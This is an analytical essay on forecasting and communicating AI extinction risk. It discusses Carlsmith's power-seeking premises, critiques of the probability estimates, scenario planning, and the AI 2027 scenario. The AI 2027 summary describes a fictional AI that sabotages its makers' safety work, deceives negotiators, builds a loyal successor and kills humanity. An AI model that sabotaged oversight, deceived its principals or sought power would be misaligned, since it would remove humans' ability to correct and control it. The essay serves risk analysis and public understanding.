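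In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal The Lancet published a ranking of hundreds of threats to health in a pyramid with four levels. Nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI are at the top. Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100* quotes the commission's description of the top level as threats with the potential to lead to human extinction by 2100. Climate change is one level down, although it is already happening, because the levels reflect how much harm a threat could do. Readers could easily mistake the ranking for a forecast, but the journal's accompanying editorial says the likelihood of both top threats "remains low" (Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*).

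The commission's list of ways AI could do such harm ends with loss of control to an AI that seeks to disempower or eliminate humans. The commission classifies this as malicious use, although such a disaster wouldn't require a malicious person. The ranking is further evidence that cautious institutions take loss of control seriously, but it doesn't show whether 0.38 per cent or 10 per cent is the better estimate.

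### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI shows how he arrived at his estimate, which a survey answer doesn't. He broke the estimate into six premises about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
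| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Building it so that it never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder than building a version that only looks safe | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

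Multiplying the probabilities is valid because each is conditional on the earlier premises. The second, for example, is the probability that the incentives would be strong if such systems were possible. Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and described it as highly unstable and subjective. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities can produce a revision of that size. Adding ten points to each of the first five raises the product to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8. Nobody can tell from the evidence whether the third premise deserves 30 per cent or 50, so an estimate made this way should be given as a range, from about 2 per cent to 12. Estimates vary even more among people who don't share Carlsmith's outlook. When he asked reviewers for their own, they ranged from about 0.00002 per cent to more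 than 77 per cent, the highest from Soares.

A long chain can also push an estimate down without good reason. Most people hesitate to write 97 per cent beside a claim about the distant future, and six cautious answers of 80 per cent multiply to only 26 per cent. The chain also covers only one route to disaster and leaves out others, such as a person deliberately using AI to make a plague. On the other hand, rejecting even one premise can bring the whole product close to zero, and a vivid story about the later steps can distract people from a weak early one.

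Splitting the argument into premises is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling who is right. Walsh, who thinks permits and courts would restrain an AI, disputes the fifth premise, while an engineer who thinks training works well disputes the third. The two would want to see completely different evidence.

Carlsmith's 5 per cent also covers outcomes other than extinction, since it includes every way humans could permanently lose power, even captivity in which they are well cared for. He assigns 95 per cent to his last premise, that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Someone who would find that kind of captivity acceptable should give the last premise a lower probability.

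### No base rate, no theory and no track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on any of these numbers. They say that past frequencies, a theory or the forecaster's record could support a probability, but that forecasts of extinction by AI have none of these.

No superintelligence has existed yet, so a forecaster has to estimate the odds from some other group of events, and the choice of group largely determines the estimate. One group is inventions that people feared would end the world, none of which has done so thus far. Another is encounters between a species and a far more capable one that wanted its land, in which the less capable species has often done badly. An optimist can start from the first group and a pessimist from the second, and past events don't show which of them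 is right.

Astronomers don't need a base rate to predict whether a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, because they can calculate its path from the laws of motion. There is no comparable theory of how training produces an AI's goals, or of how an AI with given goals would behave once it had power.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that came up often and had answers within a year or two, such as whether a government would fall. Accuracy on such questions isn't clearly evidence of accuracy about an event that would happen once, perhaps decades from now, and that they consider very unlikely. A forecaster who says 0.1 per cent for events that really have a 1 per cent chance is wrong by a factor of ten, and it would take hundreds of such forecasts to detect the error.

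Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the extinction claims themselves. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says "You need to be able to prove or disprove them", or they come to resemble religious arguments. Her criticism is fair when a warning gives neither a mechanism nor a date, but less fair to Carlsmith, because new evidence can count against most of his premises.

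Agreement between sources adds less support than it seems to. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The typical answer was 10%. The models learned from much the same text, including reports of what experts say, so their answers are closer to a single opinion than to 241 independent ones. Human experts are more independent, but many have read the same books and worked at the same few companies.

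One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that refusing to give a probability doesn't avoid the problem. Carlsmith writes that our actions "will often express 'bets'" about the future even if nobody makes a forecast. Suppose a family can insure a £200,000 house against fire for £200 a year. If they are willing to pay a fair price but turn the offer down, they are acting as if the yearly chance of losing the house were below one in 1,000. A government that lets companies build ever more capable AI likewise acts as if the danger were small enough to accept.

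This is correct, but it shows only that people who act without an estimate are also guessing, not that anyone's estimate is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government should look for policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates, which is good advice when such policies exist.

The other reply is that even a wide range can be informative, because a decision usually requires knowing only which side of some threshold the probability is on. If making developers test their agents would be worthwhile at a risk of 0.1 per cent, it would be worthwhile at either the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent or the researchers' 10 per cent. A worldwide halt to AI development would be far more expensive. If it were worthwhile only above 3 per cent, the two estimates would fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the surveys couldn't settle whether a halt was justified. The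 estimates are therefore more useful for justifying cheap precautions than for deciding about drastic ones.

That still assumes that the true figure is near the range people give, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. The estimates deserve some weight because they come from people who know the technology and can explain their reasons, but they deserve less than a measured failure rate would. Learning that half of 1,489 AI researchers gave the worst outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance is a good reason for someone new to the subject to worry more, but the figure isn't reliable enough to use in a budget.

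### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Meteorologists learn whether their probabilities are any good by keeping score. If it rains on about 10 of the 100 days for which they gave a 10 per cent chance, they are well calibrated. Another common method is the Brier score, for which a lower number is better:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

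If people are still alive after Hubinger's ten years, a forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.01, a forecast of 0.1 per cent scores 0.000001, and a forecast of zero gets a perfect 0. If everyone dies, nobody is left to work out the scores. Huang's forecast therefore gets the best score whenever anybody can check it, even if people survived by luck. Scoring extinction forecasts this way in a tournament would encourage participants to forecast zero.

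Survival is nevertheless weak evidence for the lower figure. Suppose someone considers it equally likely that the risk for the next ten years is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. People survive with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.999 in the second. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the lower figure was right rises from 50 per cent to:

0.999 / (0.999 + 0.9) ≈ 52.6 per cent

Weather forecasters can check their predictions against outcomes hundreds of times a year, but a forecast of an extreme outcome from AI can be tested only once. In 2022, FRI tried to get around this problem by rewarding participants partly for predicting what other forecasters would say. That can encourage careful thought, but it measures how well participants know other people's opinions.

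Forecasts of nearer events can be checked against what happened. FRI's 2022 tournament asked when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3 per cent chance by 2025 and experts 8.6 per cent, and it happened in July 2025. Both groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, which is a reason to distrust their low extinction estimates to the extent that they relied on slow progress. Their error doesn't show that the pessimists were right about the danger, because an AI can solve Olympiad problems without seeking power. When FRI compared accuracy on nearer-term questions with beliefs about existential risk, it found no clear relationship.

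Huang told Klein that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton was badly wrong in 2016, when he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, perhaps ten. But he told the Guardian that the idea of rogue AI agents talking to each other was dismissed as science fiction a few years ago, and "it's all happened". Both sides could point to actual outcomes, but two predictions are far too few to measure anyone's judgement.

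Forecasts of AI's effects on society can also be scored. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. The Economist Intelligence Unit rates every country's democracy, so people will be able to check the outcome in 2040, but they can score the forecast only if AI progress has been rapid.

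Carlsmith's premises suggest other questions for people who are mainly worried about losing control. His fourth premise includes a threshold of more than $1 trillion of damage by AI systems that seek power nobody meant them to have. Forecasters could give probabilities for $1 billion and $10 billion of such damage by a certain year, then check them against what happened. The attack on Hugging Face did far less damage than either amount. If much more capable agents spend the next ten years running companies and power grids without a serious case of this kind, Carlsmith's 65 per cent should come down, and so should any estimate of disempowerment that depends on it. If the damage from such cases grows every year, those estimates should go up, long before anyone knows whether humanity will survive.

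## One detailed story and a range of outcomes

A forecaster who gives human extinction a 10 per cent chance will eventually have to explain how it would happen, usually by telling a story. Many listeners then accept or reject the forecast according to whether they believe the story. They shouldn't, because the 10 per cent is the total probability of all the ways extinction could happen, and the story describes only one of them.

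Imagine a story with six steps. A company builds a superintelligence, which turns out to be misaligned. Safety tests miss this, so the company lets the AI run its business. Governments then let it run their armies, and it kills everyone with an engineered disease. Suppose each step has an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened. (The figure is invented.) The chance of the whole story is:

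0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

Every step is likely, but the story has only about a one in four chance of happening as told.

Now imagine ten independent routes to extinction, each with a 3 per cent chance. People survive only if all ten fail, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

A critic could correctly call each of these ten stories far-fetched even if the chance of extinction were one in four. The first calculation is for a conjunction, in which everything on a list has to happen, while the second is for a disjunction, in which only one thing has to.

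The second calculation depends heavily on the routes being independent. If all ten required the same misaligned AI, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of extinction could be as low as 3 per cent. If no two could happen together, it would be 30 per cent.

The probability of a story is only a lower limit on the probability of its ending. The six-step story has a 74 per cent chance of not happening as told. If people died out anyway in half of those cases, the total chance of extinction would be 63 per cent. If they died out in one in a hundred, it would be 27 per cent. Someone who finds a weak step should therefore ask what would happen without it. An AI that couldn't make a disease might use the armies instead. But if developers learned to align AI reliably, every story about a misaligned AI would become less likely, so the assumption that they fail to do so deserves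 far more argument than the disease does.

### How details make a story more convincing

Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable, but it often makes it seem so. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy in 1983. In their best-known example, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. About 85 per cent said she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

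Professional forecasters did no better. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe. The AI researchers who rated disaster from loss of control as more likely than disaster from AI in general may have made the same mistake.

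Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Each group was more likely than the other to predict the victory it had imagined.

Trying to imagine an outcome can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease said to be spreading on their campus. Imagining having the disease made students think they were more likely to catch it if its symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Extinction through a superintelligence's industrial projects is probably also hard to picture, so people who try to imagine it and fail may underestimate its likelihood.

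People also neglect whatever a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. People gave the category "all other problems" about 8 per cent. When the researchers removed several major causes from the diagram, that category should have risen to about 47 per cent, but people gave it only 14 per cent. So a reader who has seen three ways for AI to cause a disaster, and doubts all three, may conclude too quickly that there are no others.

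A story can still be a good reason to change one's mind. A person who assumed that a machine without hands could never hurt anyone learns something from a story in which it pays people to act for it. But once they have accepted that this is possible, adding named characters and dates to the story gives them no further evidence.

### Scenario planning and probabilistic forecasting

Planners have used stories about the future since the early Cold War. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote scenarios of how a nuclear war might begin and what would follow, because there had never been one to study. He insisted that some of these wars would be much worse than others, and one of his tables listed outcomes ranging from 2 million to 160 million American deaths. Many readers found this monstrous, but a government choosing between policies needs to know that the death toll could vary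 this much.

Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Shell. In 1972 his team gave Shell's managers several contrasting scenarios for the oil market. In some, the producing countries limited supply and prices jumped. The managers preferred to assume that oil would stay cheap. Wack's team concluded that this comfortable future required three very unlikely things to happen together, and called it the "three miracles" scenario. One of the three was that the producing countries would happily use up their reserves to suit their customers. The oil crisis came a year later, and prices roughly quadrupled. Admirers say the scenarios helped Shell respond faster than its rivals, though nobody can know how it would have done without them.

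Scenario planners usually write several contrasting scenarios and don't give them probabilities. They want to know whether a plan would work in each, and they worry that managers who saw the odds would prepare only for the most likely one. The British government's five scenarios for AI in 2030 follow this tradition.

A probabilistic forecaster gives the chance that a defined event will happen by a defined date. Others can later score the forecast and see its mistakes, but this only works for questions somebody has thought to ask. Scenarios are better for discovering those questions, but they can also damage judgement. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, whose research led to the idea of superforecasters, found that scenario exercises made some experts take so many futures seriously that their probabilities added up to well over 100 per cent.

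In a 2020 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining the two methods. Planners would write contrasting scenarios for the distant future. They would then look for nearer events that were likely on the way to one scenario but not another, and ask forecasters how probable those events were. As the forecasts came in, the planners would learn which scenario the world was moving towards.

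For example, suppose planners think it equally likely that one company will dominate AI and that several will stay level. They put the chance that the leaders will be within two months of each other by a certain date at 20 per cent in the first scenario and 80 per cent in the second. If the leaders are that close, the probability of the second scenario rises from 50 per cent to 80. In practice, one observation would rarely change the probability so much, but a few dozen could be very informative, even when the final outcome is too far away to score.

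### The story told in "AI 2027"

The best-known scenario about AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its main authors were Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecasters Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, with part-time help from Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people.

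The scenario is a website that readers scroll through month by month, beginning in mid-2025. A panel beside the text shows figures such as computing power and revenue, and boxes explain the reasoning. Separate supplements forecast computing power, security, the AIs' goals and the speed of progress. Its writers drafted each period by asking what would happen next, and when they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again.

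The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models, which narrows OpenBrain's lead in the race. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has goals its makers didn't intend. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, and someone leaks their memo about it to the New York Times. A committee of company and government officials then has to decide whether to keep racing or slow down, and the story has an ending for each choice.

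In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself. The American and Chinese AIs later negotiate a treaty that supposedly serves both countries but actually serves only the AIs. For a while people prosper, with cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income, though the AI could overpower them at any time. In 2030 it begins covering the land around them with factories and solar panels. After about three months it decides that people are too much in the way, kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

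The AI Futures Project adds that robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". It also describes creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves", who sit in something like an office, look at reports of events and approve of everything. These creatures aren't surviving humans, because the AI engineers them after the killing to satisfy drives left over from its training. A reader who remembers only the corgis might wrongly think the project expects humans to become pets. The story passes through something like captivity with care and a short period of displacement, then ends in elimination.

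In the slowdown ending, the company goes back to a safer kind of AI that its researchers can monitor, and people stay in control. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Filan (2026) asked why there were two endings when the authors thought the race ending was more likely. Lifland answered that they wanted to see what success would look like, and worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They also tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment within a few months, but couldn't make the politics believable.

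The two endings differ less than Wack would have wanted. They share the same timetable, leading company and misaligned AI until the autumn of 2027. Testing a policy against both would show how it performs when progress is extremely fast, but not how it performs if progress takes twenty years. The AI Futures Project has since published other scenarios, including *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind it.

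### Likely overall, unlikely in detail

Lifland told Filan that the team tried to choose what it thought most likely on the important points, such as misalignment and government involvement, and then filled in details that it knew were individually unlikely. For example, the team gave the specific goals it chose for Agent-4 perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right, because nobody can predict an AI's exact goals, but the story had to specify some.

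Always choosing the likeliest event doesn't solve the problem. Lifland gave the example of a 3 per cent chance each month that something extraordinary happens. An author who writes down the likeliest event every month will never include one. Yet over the roughly five years of the story, if the months are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 0.84

A story in which nothing surprising happens is very improbable. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more surprises, though he knows critics would have objected to whichever ones it chose.

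Some details of the scenario can be wrong without changing the ending. Many readers reject the assumption that a superintelligence would be more persuasive than any human. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander says the scenario is "overdetermined" enough for this to make little difference, since an AI that gives the best advice in the world could gain influence with only an ordinary lobbyist's skills. That is a good answer about persuasion, but it wouldn't work for misalignment, because the race ending can't happen if Agent-4 shares its makers' goals.

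The deaths in the story are less certain than a reader might guess. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50 per cent, and says many of the authors put it close to 50 per cent when they wrote the story. His reasons are much the same as Christiano's, including the possible trade with aliens. The story therefore gives a definite answer to a question on which many of its authors thought the odds were about even.

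### The most likely year and the middle year

The title of AI 2027 caused the most confusion. A note added to the foreword in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been its authors' modal year for AGI and that their medians were later. The modal year is the single most likely one, while the median is the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

The two can be far apart when a distribution is skewed. A technology can't arrive before today, but it could take decades longer than expected, so the late side has a long tail. Here is an invented forecast, made at the end of 2025, for the arrival of some kind of AI:

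| Year | Chance of arriving in that year | Chance of having arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 16% | 26% |
| 2028 | 12% | 38% |
| 2029 | 9% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031 | 6% | 61% |
| 2032 | 5% | 66% |
| Later or never | 34% | |

The mode is 2027, the year with the highest chance. The median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative chance passes 50 per cent. The forecaster can truthfully say both that 2027 is the most likely year and that there is a 74 per cent chance that the AI won't exist by the end of it.

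The forecast also moves later as time passes without the event. If the AI hasn't arrived by the start of 2028, the first two rows drop out and the forecaster divides the remaining probabilities by 0.74. The mode becomes 2028 and the median 2032. A newspaper might report that the forecaster had pushed the date back by two years, even though the forecaster had learned only that the AI hadn't arrived yet.

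A story with several stages has a similar problem. Take a project with two independent stages, each equally likely to last one, two or nine years. The median for each stage is two years, so a story that gives both stages their median length ends after four years. But in five of the nine equally likely combinations, the project takes ten years or more. Lifland's forecasts show a milder version of this effect. When he spoke to Filan, his median dates for an AI that fully automates coding and for one that beats top experts at nearly everything were three years apart, but his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years.

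### How the press read it

Some news outlets treated the scenario as a prediction that AI would end humanity in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) listed errors in articles from the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, Inc and the Daily Mirror. Inc's headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The forecasters had never been confident that even AGI would arrive in 2027, and in the story people don't die until 2030.

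Several of the articles also compared the old mode with a new median. This gave the wrong starting point and made the change look larger than it was. Comparing 2027 in the table with a later forecaster's 2033 would have the same effect. The press was right that the forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 when the scenario came out to the end of 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's went from 2031 to the start of 2035. Some articles also attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo.

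The authors were partly responsible. They put a year in the title, and the AI Futures Project concedes that it hadn't reported its old medians prominently. The foreword calls the story "one of many possible futures" but also says "Our goal is predictive accuracy". Even the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose endorsement appears there, called it a "scenario-type prediction". A careful reader could find out what the authors believed, but many people who heard about the scenario never read it.

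Using the mode can be defended because a 26 per cent chance of superhuman AI within two years would be alarming, and people who need to prepare early would not see that risk in a story set at the median. However, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Lifland says that by the time the median had moved to 2028, changing the dates would have taken a great deal of work. Keeping 2027 was understandable, but the team did so partly because the draft was nearly finished.

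### Objections to the model and the later grading

Alexander wrote that the supplements turned a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". Lifland was more modest, telling Filan that the team made the computing forecasts early and used them in the story, but that the forecasts of when AI would automate coding came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning. Showing that those later forecasts are faulty therefore weakens the support for the date but doesn't affect the rest of the plot.

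Critics did find faults. Part of the model extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In one version this length first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve reaches infinity after 45 months whether AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes or of a millionth of a second, so within that version an early date depends very little on what AI can do now. A modeller can defend such a curve as an approximation for a few years, but needs strong evidence for the 10 per cent, and the critics found the evidence thin. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and changed the model, but rejected the suggestion that the whole exercise was worthless.

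The AI Futures Project also compared the first months of its own story with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It concluded that progress on the measurable predictions was going at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. The best score on a well-known coding test reached 74.5 per cent in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, although the project admits that some of these were easy.

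Later in the year, the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent of the story's pace. At 75 per cent, AI would take over coding at the leading company in mid-2027, a few months later than in the story. The largest error, by the survey the team had chosen, was in how much the public would care about AI. The story also has China merging its AI projects into one in mid-2026, which hadn't happened. According to the update, the team's forecasts now assume AI advances as fast as technically feasible, so a law or a pause that slowed development would delay the predicted event without showing that the forecast was wrong.

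The authors chose the measures and graded themselves, so an outsider might give lower grades. But a story that predicted far faster progress than occurred would have scored much worse, and few people who write about the future make their mistakes so easy to find. The grades support the story's account of how quickly AI improves, but they provide almost no evidence about its ending, because the predictions whose dates have passed concern test scores, revenue and computing power, not what a superintelligence would do with people.

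One of the errors shows how Scoblic and Tetlock's method could work here. The story puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the AI Futures Project judged in early 2026 that the top American companies were within about two months of each other. That is evidence for the scenario with three close rivals. If forecasters had attached probabilities to the size of the lead in each scenario beforehand, everyone could have seen how strong that evidence was.

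### When an extreme pathway becomes "business as usual"

Climate scientists had a similar problem with a scenario called RCP8.5. It is one of four pathways researchers developed for climate models around 2010. The number means that by 2100 greenhouse gases and other human influences trap an extra 8.5 watts of energy per square metre of the Earth's surface. The pathway combines a large population, slow technological progress and heavy use of coal. It is useful to modellers partly because its strong effect is easier to distinguish from natural variation.

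Many studies and news reports then described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", as if the world would follow it without new policies. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that the pathway was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future and would require roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. They judged that existing policies were much more likely to lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100 than to the 5°C or so that RCP8.5 implies.

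Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway the same year, pointing out that total emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 very closely. That is a reasonable argument for using it to study the next few decades, but a much weaker one for using it to study 2100, because the pathways diverge mostly in later years. Similarly, if events in the early chapters of "AI 2027" happen roughly on schedule, that doesn't show that the last chapters will come true.

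The two misreadings differed. People took RCP8.5, a high-end pathway, for the expected future. "AI 2027" presented 2027 as roughly the most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, and people took "most likely" to mean "likely". But both mistakes invite the same overreaction. Someone who learns that RCP8.5 is improbable may decide that climate change isn't serious, though 3°C of warming would do enormous damage. If 2027 ends without superhuman AI, people will probably mock the scenario, and some will conclude that the danger was imaginary. The table's forecaster would have given that outcome for 2027 a 74 per cent probability.

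### Lists of routes and ranges of outcomes

Describing several ways a catastrophe could happen avoids tying the danger to one story. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman classify ways AI could be involved in the deaths of all or almost all humans, and give an example story for each. They present these as possibilities that people can work to avoid, not as inevitable outcomes.

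A list like this helps against the mistake people made with the car diagram, because it shows readers more of the causes. It also shows which precautions would block several routes. Better defences against engineered disease, for example, would help whether a terrorist or an AI released it. But a longer list doesn't mean a greater danger. An author can divide "an AI releases a disease" into ten stories about ten diseases, which gives readers more frightening things to imagine without changing the total probability. To get that probability from the list, somebody would have to estimate the probability of each route and how far the routes depend on one another.

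The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired with the backing of more than 30 countries, instead gives a range of plausible paths for AI progress between now and 2030. Progress could slow down or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for instance because AI begins to speed up AI research. "AI 2027" is a detailed version of the third possibility. The range is much harder to remember than the story of Agent-4 and can't be acted out in a tabletop exercise. But it is far more likely to include what actually happens, and a government can use it to check whether a plan made for one speed of progress would fail at another.

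## How to state an extreme scenario

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his warning drew more than 110 million views on X. Many readers learned from the reaction that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how differently people understood those estimates. Inside a lab, "10 per cent" can express enormous uncertainty about something that has never happened. To people outside the labs, it sounded like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

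### What people hear in a word or a percentage

Words cause even more confusion than percentages. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official told him that he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Readers' interpretations of Christiano's "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI would probably vary about as widely.

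David Budescu and colleagues found the same problem with the IPCC's climate reports in a 2014 study, which showed sentences from the reports to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. People tended to read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, placing "very likely" below its official minimum of 90 per cent and "very unlikely" above its official maximum of 10 per cent. Printing the numbers beside the words brought people's readings closer to the official meanings, though many still misread the terms.

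This mistake exaggerates the danger of a rare disaster. Someone who calls extinction "very unlikely", meaning 1 per cent, may leave the audience thinking the chance is 20 per cent. Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people also interpret the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is worse.

### Fear works better with something to do

In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave students at Yale leaflets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The frightening leaflets made students say they were keener to get vaccinated, but had little effect on who went. Warned students were much more likely to go if they also got a campus map with the health centre marked on it and were asked to plan a time to go. About 28 per cent of those given these instructions had the injection, compared with 3 per cent of those given only a warning. The instructions didn't work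 without a warning.

Later research mostly agrees. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers on fear appeals in 2015 and found that the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of a group of 100 up about 11 places. The effect was 0.43 when the message told people they could do something effective, and 0.21 when it didn't.

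Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon's warning didn't answer the most essential question, what to do about it. That question is harder to answer for superintelligence than for tetanus, because one person can't do much alone. Climate change has the same difficulty. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) describes a tournament of messages, some of which tried to convince people that their actions have an effect. According to Vote Earth Now's *What behavioral strategies motivate climate action?*, those messages strengthened people's belief that their actions mattered but didn't consistently inspire them to act. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future did more to inspire action.

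Hope may also help. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that positive messages did best in a test of 17 approaches on 31,324 US residents.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

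The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. This is good evidence that a few headlines don't distract readers from immediate harms, but much weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage or what would happen in a parliament with time to pass only one bill.

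A longer argument can change estimates more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, where Soares gave a talk and then responded to a moderator's counterarguments and the audience's questions. The mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose by about 6 percentage points. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it.

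The study had no control group, and Soares co-wrote it. Participants, especially newcomers, also became more confident, which is the study's most uncomfortable result. Although an hour's discussion can teach people a lot about the arguments, it can't justify much more confidence in a number that Hinton calls a wild guess.

Telling the story of one victim helps only a little. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people read about a harm from AI, either through one person's story or through statistics. Both versions raised concern, and the story raised it more, but the difference was tiny (a regression coefficient of 0.06).

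Making a risk feel personal has a larger effect, though mainly on feelings. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a story about their own lives under a future policy, with an AI as co-author. Compared with a standard short text, the stories made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellite cybersecurity. The effect on policy attitudes was only 0.16 for science funding, but 0.54 for satellite cybersecurity.

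Extinction tends to come last when researchers ask which AI harms would move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. This method ranks the messages but doesn't measure whether any of them changes minds. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI.

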